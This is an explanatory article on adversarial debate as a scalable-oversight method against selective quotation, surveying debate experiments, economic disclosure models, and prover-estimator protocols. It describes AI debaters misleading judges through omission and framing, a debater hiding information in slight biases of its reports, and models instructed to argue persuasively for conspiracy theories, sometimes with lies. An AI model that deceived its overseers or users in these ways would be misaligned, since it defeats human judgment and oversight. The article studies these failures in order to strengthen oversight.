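# Adversarial debate as a check on cherry-picking and selective quotation

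## Selective quotation and the two ways of hearing an expert

Selective quotation, or cherry-picking, means quoting a source accurately while leaving out passages that would change the reader's conclusion. It works on people who cannot or do not read the source, such as a juror who hears extracts from a long contract or someone who asks an AI system what a thousand pages of documents contain.

An old remedy for selective quotation is to hear a second expert who has read the same source and has a reason to argue the other side. AI safety researchers adopted this idea in 2018 and called it debate, because they expected AI systems to know things that their human supervisors could not check. In most experiments since then, two advocates read a text, and a judge who has not read it hears them argue and chooses between two answers. Judge accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct, and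 guessing would give 50%. For comparison, another judge hears a single advocate without knowing whether that advocate is defending the correct answer.

### Three ways to mislead with a quotation

Suppose a letter of reference says, "In her first year her work was brilliant. Since then it has been poor." An advocate for the candidate could invent a quotation, such as "the best engineer we ever had". The advocate could also quote only the first sentence, or quote both but frame them wrongly by claiming that the decline began when a new manager cut her budget, although the letter mentions no manager or budget. All three give the listener a better opinion of the candidate than the letter supports, but only the first uses a made-up quotation.

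Matching quotations to their source therefore catches only invented quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a typical check in its experiments with language models. The software marks a quotation as verified if it exactly matches text in the source, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. "In her first year her work was brilliant" would pass. So would both sentences together with the commentary about the imaginary manager, since the software checks only the words inside the quotation marks. The check is still necessary because, as Khan and colleagues point out, an advocate for the wrong answer could otherwise make up a completely different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

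The same gap appeared in an earlier system, GopherCite, which answered questions and backed each answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and cited the company's slogan. Human raters accepted the answer as supported by the evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report this case in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They also list cherry-picking among the method's limits, because a citation to one study can convince a reader who does not know that several later studies failed to replicate it. They suggest adding an adversary that searches for and quotes evidence against the claim.

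### The 2018 proposal

That adversary comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In the proposed game, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. It relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent could easily win by refuting a lie.

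The exchange can stay short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each speaker gives the one fact that most damages what the other has just said, rather than listing every merit of both places. This helps the listener when the danger is that a fact has been left out.

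Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small pieces of sources too large to show the judge, on the condition that a revealed piece cannot be a lie. An agent therefore can't invent evidence, but it can leave evidence out, and its opponent has to reveal what is missing. Their one reported experiment works the same way. Two agents saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One agent named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. Neither could falsify a pixel, but the dishonest agent could choose pixels that gave a false impression. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it was shown six random pixels. In the debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images, even though the experimenters tried all nine false digits on each image and counted it as a loss for the honest agent if any of them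 succeeded.

The liar's remaining successes tended to come when the evidence against it was a missing stroke. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, because the rules allowed the agents to reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest agent could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption needed testing on people. Judges may believe whatever fits their prior opinions, and some questions require weighing many strands of evidence, while a debate follows only one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also asked whether the assumption holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check. Selective quotation is hard to classify this way, because each quotation is very easy to check, but the opponent has to find the passage the advocate left out and show a judge who doesn't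 know the text why it matters. Framing is even harder to police. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### Debate and consultancy, step by step

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest set of debate rules, written for human debaters and judges. A debate runs as follows.

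1. The experimenters choose a question about a story, with one correct and one incorrect answer, and assign the answers at random to two debaters. Both debaters read the story and can consult it throughout. The judge sees the question and the two answers.
2. The judge writes down how probable each answer seems.
3. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can react to the other.
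4. From then on the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 may be verified quotation, highlighted in yellow. The judge can ask questions and must update the probabilities, which the debaters see.
5. After any round the judge may stop, and the current probabilities become the verdict.

The judge sees the debaters' latest speeches only when both have arrived, because the debater with the wrong answer often takes longer to write. Stories in the experiment averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of the text.

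The scoring discourages judges from overstating their confidence and from prolonging a debate needlessly. A judge scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge assigns to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who puts 90% on the right answer scores −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.32. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting their real degree of belief. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length.

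Consultancy keeps the question, the two answers and the hidden text, but removes one of the experts. The remaining expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer and alternates with the judge, who asks questions and decides when to stop. The consultant's limits are twice a debater's, at 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so that a round contains as much material as a round of debate. If the consultant leaves out a damaging passage, only the judge's questions might bring it to light.

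The experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. If consultants always defended the right answer, a judge could score 100% by agreeing with every one of them, without weighing any evidence. With an even split, a judge who always agrees would score 50%, the same as guessing, and debate has the same baseline. Michael and colleagues were also worried about training AI assistants on human ratings. If raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, training rewards answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Consultancy is meant as the worst case of this problem. Real assistants may well be right more than half the time, as they acknowledge, so a win for debate over consultancy does not prove that two opposed advocates beat one adviser who is usually honest.

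Khan and colleagues adapted the rules for language models. Their debates last three rounds, and the two models write at the same time in each round. Each model can write up to 150 words per round, compared with 300 for a consultant. In the simplest version, the judge reads the finished transcript without asking questions.

The experiments also differ from the 2018 proposal, in which agents choose their own answers and may agree. In the experiments, someone always has to defend the wrong answer, which lets the experimenters measure how often that person persuades the judge. Michael and colleagues also don't tell judges to rule automatically against a debater caught in a lie, since an honest debater can misread a story.

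### QuALITY

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. The texts are roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words long, and most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The question writers had read the whole text. Other people then tried to answer with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose. A question counted as hard if most of them failed but readers with unlimited time agreed on a clear answer. Keyword search is not enough to answer the 3,360 hard questions.

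Human readers who had ample time scored 93.5% on the full set, while the best model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%. Models have since closed that gap. Khan and colleagues report that by 2024 a language model that could read the story scored 92.5% on a two-answer version of the hard questions. The collection is still useful for debate because the judge can't see the story, and the fiction is too old and obscure for the judge to rely on outside knowledge. Experimenters usually keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers found most tempting. A long story tends to contain many lines that make the tempting answer look right.

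### The alien ship

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, print one such dispute, chosen at random from their data. They paid professional writers to argue for each answer and other writers to write one reply to each argument. The judges could also look at the story for a limited time, and the arguments did not make the judges more accurate. In the printed exchange, the writers use omission and framing even though the text is verified.

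In the story *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), four people walking on the Moon enter a huge metal hull, the door shuts, and a machine flies them towards its makers' planet. One of them, Kane, gets drunk and beats his fist bloody against a wall. The machine begs him to stop: "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition." The question is what the ship's main concern is. In both answers, it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed. The recipients are its masters in the correct answer and bounty hunters who are after the passengers in the incorrect one.

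Both advocates quoted that same line. The correct advocate read it plainly and added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The incorrect advocate noted that "masters" is plural and that bounty hunters typically want captives undamaged. This advocate invented nothing, and the inference is not unreasonable on its own. A judge who saw only that argument would have had little evidence against it.

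The reply repeated that there are no bounty hunters in the story and supplied what was missing by quoting the machine's own account of its makers' purpose: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The machine goes on to explain that they left the ship on the Moon thousands of years ago because they were curious about what humans would become, which does not fit with hunters pursuing particular people.

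The opposing advocate replied that the correct advocate was hiding the masters' ill intent and that the masters had set a trap for these specific humans. It quoted two snippets as evidence, "The end of the line" and "like rabbits in a snare!" In Smith's text, Kane grunts the first when he reaches a blank wall at the end of a corridor, before anyone aboard has heard of any masters. The second ends his account of how the aliens placed the ship there when humans still lived in caves, to catch whoever eventually turned up, which contradicts the claim that the trap was meant for these humans. A word-for-word check would pass both quotes, though neither supports the claim. Parrish and colleagues noticed more generally that writers defending a wrong answer sometimes took facts out of context and sometimes lied.

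The advocate for the correct answer also made a mistake, claiming that nobody in the story calls the passengers captives. Just after the passage the advocate quoted, Kane complains that "we'll be prisoners". With another turn, the opponent could have used that line to make an honest advocate look careless, even though the point doesn't affect the answer.

### Claims of absence

A judge would have to read the whole text to confirm a claim like "nothing in the text says otherwise," but a single quotation is enough to refute it. Menick and colleagues saw that a short quotation can hardly ever prove a negative, and proposed counting such a claim as supported if an adversary fails to produce evidence against it. One of the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments made this kind of claim, arguing that "nowhere" does a narrator express admiration for a certain character. The opponent had the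 whole story to search, and one admiring sentence would have refuted the claim.

The same words are very weak evidence when they come from a lone consultant. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts in which human judges had gone wrong and found consultants who quoted whatever seemed to help them and avoided the passages that would have proved them wrong. The judges asked for contrary evidence and often got none. They could not tell an honest consultant who had no such evidence from a dishonest one who was withholding it.

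However, an opponent's silence is only as informative as the opponent's search. An opponent may be silent because they looked everywhere and found nothing, or because they overlooked the decisive passage or spent the turn on something else. Michael and colleagues mention a cautious alternative, in which judges decide only when one side has offered positive proof. This rule would protect judges from careless opponents, but debate would lose some of the power that the 2018 proposal drew from treating an unrefuted claim as true.

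## Formal models: when an opponent brings out what an advocate omits

Economists were studying what can be inferred from silence decades before anyone proposed debate for AI systems. In their models, a decision maker hears from people who have something to gain from the decision and who cannot lie but can withhold some of what they know. An advocate who may use only verified quotations is in much the same position.

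### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant in a town a hygiene grade from 1 to 5. Owners can choose whether to display their certificates in the window, but nobody can forge one. If no certificates were displayed, diners would expect the average grade, which is 3 if all grades are equally common. Owners with a 5 would therefore gain by showing theirs. An empty window would then mean a 4 at best, and diners would expect about 2.5, so owners with a 4 would want to show their certificates too. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and then the 2s. In the end only restaurants with a 1 have empty windows, so diners know the grade even when no certificate is displayed.

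Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties, which is commonly believed to bring out all the relevant information, may be unnecessary. One party is enough if the decision maker knows which facts matter, knows what the party wants, and is sophisticated enough to treat an omission as bad news. A judge who hears a single consultant could likewise reason that the consultant would have quoted any line that settled the question.

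This requires the judge to know what evidence to expect. A tourist who has never heard of hygiene grades won't notice a missing certificate, and a judge who can't see the source text is often in the same position. *Strategic Argumentation* models a similar problem, in which one expert cannot lie but can present arguments selectively. Its motivating example is a patient who relies on her doctor because she doesn't know which factors to consider, while the doctor may profit from one of the treatments. The judge also has to know that the expert has the evidence. If inspectors have not yet visited some restaurants, an owner with a bad grade can leave the window empty and pass for one who is still waiting for an inspection.

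Adding a competitor does not always help a judge who misses these inferences. Two restaurants on the same street compete for diners, but if both have a hygiene rating of 1, neither gains by mentioning it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It works much better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are when two advocates argue for opposite answers. Any mistake the judge is about to make then hurts one of the parties, who has both the missing fact and a reason to reveal it. The judge therefore needs less prior knowledge and less suspicion, and sometimes neither.

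The perfectly sceptical judge is an idealization, and economists have tested in the laboratory how closely real people resemble it. The case for an opponent is stronger the further people fall short of that ideal.

### When nobody can prove the whole claim

Unlike the restaurant owner, who can prove the grade, an advocate cannot prove an answer outright if it rests on a claim of absence. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies speakers who know the truth, speak in turn and can prove only some of what they claim. The decision maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. The paper gives the conditions under which the decision maker still has a rule that always leads to the right conclusion. When the decision maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough.

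In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe a rule under which the listener believes one particular party unless the other refutes that party's claim. This can work without the first party proving anything, provided that the second can disprove the claim whenever it is false. The rule formalizes the practice of treating a claim of absence as true if it goes unrefuted.

### Advocates who may not find the evidence

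Real advocates search imperfectly, so a judge sometimes has to decide a case in which neither side has proved anything. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator's own investigation was on average as informative as what the parties knew. Shin attributes the advantage to the arbitrator's ability to place the burden of proof on one of the parties.

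A rent dispute shows how this helps, using numbers that are not Shin's. In this example, the tenant has paid in half of all disputes. A tenant who has paid can produce a receipt 90% of the time, and when the tenant has not paid, the landlord can prove it 50% of the time. If neither side proves anything, the tenant probably did not pay, because a tenant who had paid would usually have a receipt. An arbitrator who rules against the tenant in these cases is right 90% of the time when the tenant paid and every time when the tenant did not, which averages to 95%. An investigator who uncovers the truth in 70% of cases of either kind, and guesses in the rest, is right only 85% of the time.

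The same reasoning applies to the bounty hunters in *The Snare*. If neither advocate quotes a decisive line, the judge has reason to rule against the bounty hunters, because a line mentioning them would have been easy to quote.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached a less favourable conclusion. In their model, evidence is costly to produce. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the two parties' most favourable pieces of evidence, whereas a neutral investigator uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is impartial, and neither procedure is always better. This result bears on questions about the general drift of a long text, where the most striking line on each side can be a poor guide to the rest.

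Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why paying two partisans to search for evidence can be cheaper than paying one neutral researcher. In their model, a decision maker can favour one cause, favour the opposite cause or keep the status quo. Evidence for each cause takes effort to find, and the researchers' pay can depend only on the decision. If evidence turns up for both causes, it cancels out and the decision maker keeps the status quo, just as if nobody had found anything.

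A neutral researcher who looks for evidence on both sides therefore risks finding evidence that cancels out what they already have. Suppose each search succeeds 40% of the time and the researcher gets a bonus whenever the decision departs from the status quo. One search earns the bonus 40% of the time. A second search raises that to only 48%, because exactly one of the two has to succeed. Suppose instead that two advocates each get a bonus only if their own cause wins. Even if the opponent also searches, searching raises an advocate's chance of winning from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6), three times the 8-point gain from the researcher's second search.

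### A judge who has time for two facts

Glazer and Rubinstein limit how much the judge can hear. Five facts bear on a choice between two options. Each fact supports one option, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the option supported by at least three facts is correct. Both debaters know all five facts. They can't lie and can mention only facts that support their own side, and the judge hears two facts in total.

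A listener who hears one speaker and accepts any two favourable facts makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 combinations. In all ten, the speaker cherry-picks by mentioning the only two favourable facts and omitting the three on the other side. Even without an opponent, the listener can do better by numbering the facts 1 to 5 and accepting a pair only if both facts come from 1, 2 and 3 or both come from 4 and 5. A speaker with three or more favourable facts always has such a pair. A speaker with only two has one in four of the ten combinations, so mistakes fall from ten to four.

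Adding an opponent does not improve on this if the two debaters speak at the same time and give one fact each. The best rule then makes five mistakes. If the second debater speaks after hearing the first, the best rule makes three. In this model, an opponent helped only when able to reply, which is a reason to look closely at what happens after the simultaneous opening statements in later experiments.

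The listener's rule in the best sequential debate is strange:

| Fact the first debater raises | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 1 and 4 support the first debater. The opponent can answer either one with fact 2, and rightly wins. If fact 2 also supports the first debater, she can raise fact 1 and the opponent has no valid answer. All five facts are equally good evidence, but only fact 2 answers fact 1, so an opponent who replies with a different fact in effect admits that fact 2 supports the first debater.

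Glazer and Rubinstein think people already judge replies in a similar way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has quoted an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can answer with an equally favourable report on Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% preferred Wednesday. A listener who hears about Thursday may suspect that Wednesday's report was bad for the student's side.

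But ordinary people do not memorize the table above, so Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a more natural rule, with five cities as the five facts. The second debater has to answer an East Asian city with another East Asian city, and any other city with one from outside the region. Sequential debate under this rule leads to seven mistakes, compared with only four when a single speaker must present two cities from the same group. A debate judged by a poor rule can therefore lead to more mistakes than hearing one speaker who has to meet a well-chosen requirement.

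They mention another arrangement in which the listener never reaches the wrong decision. The first debater names three facts that she claims support her side, without proving any of them. The second wins by showing that one of the three actually supports him. He can do this exactly when she has fewer than three supporting facts, because at least one of her claims must then be false. The listener sees at most one piece of evidence. Naming three facts commits the first debater to a complete case that her opponent can test, whereas presenting two isolated favourable facts does not.

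### What an opponent adds, in numbers

The following example combines these ideas and applies them to a hidden text, using illustrative numbers that are not taken from the models above. A question has one correct and one incorrect answer. The advocate for the correct answer finds a decisive quotation with probability *q* = 0.7, and the advocate for the incorrect answer has none. A consultant working alone defends the correct answer half the time.

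A trusting judge agrees with whatever a lone consultant argues, so accuracy is 50%. In a debate, the same judge picks the advocate with the decisive quotation and guesses if nobody has one. Accuracy is

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2 = 85%.

A sceptical judge gets the same 85% accuracy from one consultant by agreeing only when the consultant produces a decisive quotation. The judge then accepts 70% of the correct consultants and rejects all of the incorrect ones. Debate does not improve this judge's accuracy. As in Milgrom and Roberts, an opponent makes up for a trusting judge's lack of scepticism.

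How well the sceptic's rule works depends on how often consultants are honest. If 90% of them defended the correct answer, a judge who trusted every consultant would be right 90% of the time. A judge who rejected every consultant without a decisive quotation would be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1), because 30% of honest consultants would have no such quotation and would be wrongly rejected.

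Now suppose the incorrect advocate sometimes finds a look-alike, a genuine quotation that seems decisive when the judge cannot see its surroundings. The line "like rabbits in a snare!" served this purpose in the dispute about the alien ship. Let the probability of finding one be *r* = 0.6, independently of whether the correct advocate finds the real thing. The sceptical judge now wrongly accepts 60% of the incorrect consultants, and accuracy falls to

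(1 + *q* − *r*)/2 = 55%.

With debate, the judge is also right 55% of the time. Only the correct advocate has a quotation in 28% of cases. Both advocates have one in 42% and neither does in 12%, and in those cases the judge can only guess and is right half the time, which adds 27 percentage points. In this model, hearing two advocates each present their own best quotation does not make an already sceptical judge more accurate.

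The benefit comes when the opponent can answer. If the correct advocate exposes a look-alike with probability *c* = 0.8, for example by quoting the sentence before it, the share of look-alikes that survive falls from *r* = 0.6 to *r*(1 − *c*) = 0.12, and accuracy rises to (1 + 0.7 − 0.12)/2 = 79%.

| What the advocates can do | One consultant, trusting judge | One consultant, sceptical judge | Debate |
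|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct advocate can find a convincing quotation | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| The incorrect advocate can also find a look-alike | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| The opponent can expose look-alikes | 50% | 55% | 79% |

The last row assumes that the incorrect advocate can't discredit genuine quotations in the same way. If that advocate succeeds with probability *d*, accuracy becomes

(1 + *q*(1 − *d*) − *r*(1 − *c*))/2.

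With *d* = 0.2, debate gives 72%. With *d* = 0.8, which makes sound and misleading quotations equally easy to discredit, it gives 51%, worse than with no reply. Rebuttal helps only if *rc* is larger than *qd*. The 2018 assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie means that *c* is high and *d* is low, but the debate format guarantees neither.

The models and the arithmetic together suggest five conditions for an opponent to bring out what an advocate has omitted:

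1. Both advocates have equal access to the text, and enough time and skill to search it. An opponent who has seen only half the document cannot expose omissions from the other half.
2. Their interests are opposed. Two advisers who earn the same commission may both leave out the same drawback.
3. The judge can check the evidence. Vaccari (2023) studied two equally informed senders with conflicting interests who may misreport at a cost. When they are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively expensive, the decision maker can rely on them. Quotation software makes it impossible to misreport the words of a text, but misreporting their meaning stays cheap.
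4. There is enough room to quote the omitted passage and whatever the judge needs to understand it. If the limit allows one line and the correction takes a paragraph, *c* falls.
5. The judge can follow the correction. If only half of the successful exposures in the example register with the judge, the effective value of *c* is 0.4 and accuracy drops from 79% to 67%.

### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

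In all of these models, an informed opponent knows what is wrong with a misleading case. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that this was often not true when they ran debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

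The debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim holds and supports the answer, then defends the claim with further claims of the same kind. After enough steps, some of these claims are probably false, but nobody knows which. The honest opponent can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could make the same objection to a long argument that is sound.

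Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A standard test shows that the number has factors without finding them. A debater who denies that it has any can divide the argument into two claims, that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than the test. However, they could not find a similar sign in their physics examples.

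When the source is a short story, an opponent can usually find the omitted passage by rereading the text. Omissions are harder to expose when the source is a huge archive or the answer rests on hundreds of small inferences.

Barnes and Christiano also found that some dishonest debaters misled through framing, making only correct claims that together gave a false impression. The rules made debaters choose one of the opponent's claims to dispute, and the honest debater had no false one to choose. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could then dispute what the claims implied.

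Five years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules under which the opponent does not have to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, divides her answer into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim until a human can judge what is left. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses the same number of points.

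Suppose Alice hides one false claim among a hundred and doesn't know which it is. Bob can protect himself by stating his honest uncertainty, a 99% chance that each claim is true. To gain, Alice would have to point to a claim where he is badly wrong, and she knows no better than he does which one that is.

The difficulty now falls on honest provers. If all hundred claims are true and the answer depends on every one of them, Bob can still give each 99% while insisting that the answer is false, and none of his numbers is far off. Alice therefore needs an argument that tolerates small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. A chain of a hundred necessary steps has *ρ* = 100. If the claim is that most studies of a drug found it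 effective, and two thirds of them did, *ρ* is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

They prove that an honest prover can earn a positive reward against any estimator if the argument is stable and the prover can answer its parts correctly. An estimator with comparable computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, whether or not the argument is stable. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims per step, so each step must contain only a few. The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

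In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes welcomed the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples in the 2020 report. The original problem was to tell sound fragile arguments from unsound ones, and the new rules reject both. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but they leave open how often this happens and whether a human judge could tell that the pieces are independent. Irving added that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, and he expects that a much stronger model could make some arguments that Bob could not defend against. Debaters therefore need an equal ability to understand the text as well as equal access to it.

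Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. In their example, Alice has to label every published paper on a topic by whether it is correct and supports her claim, and the majority decides. If she says that two thirds do but the majority is against her, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as favourable must be mislabelled, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a false label by checking one of them at random. Ten independent picks would catch her about 94% of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one false label could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob may then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

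These rules work well for catching someone who cherry-picks studies, provided the judge can tell that the list of papers is complete. Alice cannot leave out an unfavourable paper without labelling it falsely, and Bob does not need to know in advance which label is false.

The new protocol covers the same class of stable arguments as its predecessor, with stronger guarantees. It works on each question rather than on average, and each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. But each further level of argument makes a false answer harder to detect. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, one run is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

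It is still uncertain how far the theory applies to actual language models. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of questions a judge must answer grows only logarithmically, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It lists as an open problem whether debates between real models behave this way.

A debater can make small distortions even when the verdict is mathematically sound. Holland and colleagues analysed a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses a challenge only if the judge finds a report too far from the truth. A debater can skew each report by less than the permitted error, win the debate, and still convey information about an unrelated matter, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest having the opponent check for a consistent bias across several rounds, which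 narrows the range of distortions that go unpunished but gives the judge more work.

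## Studies of readers given one selective account

Real readers are more trusting than the ideal judge in the economic models, who is so suspicious that a lone advocate gains little by leaving out evidence. Psychologists have measured how much people favour the only side they have heard, and AI researchers have since run related tests on people talking to language models and on the models themselves.

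### Hearing one side and knowing it

In one experiment, students read about David Thornton, a union representative who visited a drug store to talk to employees on the shop floor, as he had done for years. The manager told him he would be arrested unless he left or met employees in a back room during breaks. Thornton refused, the police handcuffed him for trespassing, and he later sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store had suddenly changed an old practice to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the union contract allowed the manager to make this demand.

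This was one of six disputes that Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) used in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. Every student read a paragraph of background. Some also read the arguments for one side, while others, the jurors, read both sides and voted. The students predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number. The instructions repeatedly reminded students who read one side that the jurors had seen more than they had.

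The arguments added no facts to those in the background, and their reasoning was unsurprising. Anyone could have worked out roughly what the store would say about its contract. A reader who allowed fully for the arguments they hadn't seen would therefore have made much the same prediction whichever side they had read.

The 137 students in the first experiment did not manage this. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both sides predicted 11.3. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups was 4.9 votes, up from 2.8.

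One-sided readers were also slightly more confident, although they should have been less so, because they had an additional reason to be unsure. Their ranges were 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides, and the video experiment produced a difference of the same size. Brenner and colleagues think people judge how reliable their information is by how consistent it is, and one side's story contains no contradictions.

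The evidence that one-sided readers were less accurate is weaker. Students who had read only the defendant's arguments predicted the votes as accurately as those who had read everything, and in the video experiment the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The bias was largest in disputes where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. Six disputes are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, hearing only one side does the most harm in close cases.

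In the last experiment, asking students to consider the arguments they had not seen removed more than half of the bias. Before predicting the vote, half of the students rated whether those arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had seen. The gap between the two sides was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the group that went straight to the prediction. On average, the students who gave ratings expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. This suggests that the other group had hardly thought about the other side, rather than formed a low opinion of it.

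The students also had sound views about confidence when the experimenters asked them directly. In the group that answered the extra question, 60% said they would be more confident after reading both sides. In the earlier experiments, however, people who actually read both sides were less confident.

These results concern predictions about other people's votes, so they do not show how often a one-sided account changes someone's own verdict. A reader could also reconstruct the withheld arguments from the background. A judge who sees a text only through an advocate's quotations has a harder task, because thinking about the other side may make the judge more cautious but cannot reveal what the omitted passage contains.

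### When the other side argues badly

Hearing the other side doesn't always correct the imbalance. In four experiments on disputes, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that hearing a case for one side that independent readers judged weak often made people more confident that the opposing side was right.

This is a reasonable response if the listener assumes that each side has presented its best evidence. But if the advocate for the correct answer has searched the text badly, their weak case may leave the judge more confident in the wrong answer than if the judge had heard only the opponent.

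### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

An advocate for a conspiracy theory usually has to leave out a lot of evidence, because most of what is available contradicts the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well language models promote such theories, with 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

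The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The instructions allowed the model to lie in two of them and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
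| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard model, lying allowed | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard model, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them on average, even though an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Large changes were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

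The instruction to be accurate reduced the model's success in promoting the theories by roughly two thirds and had no detectable effect on its success in arguing against them. Part of this reduction came from about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, in which the model failed to do so and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

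In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory, and its persuasive effect was 64% of the standard model's when that model was free to lie. Having to be accurate therefore reduced the effect by only about a third. The true figure may be somewhat different, since the model may have argued more often for the theories that were easiest to support.

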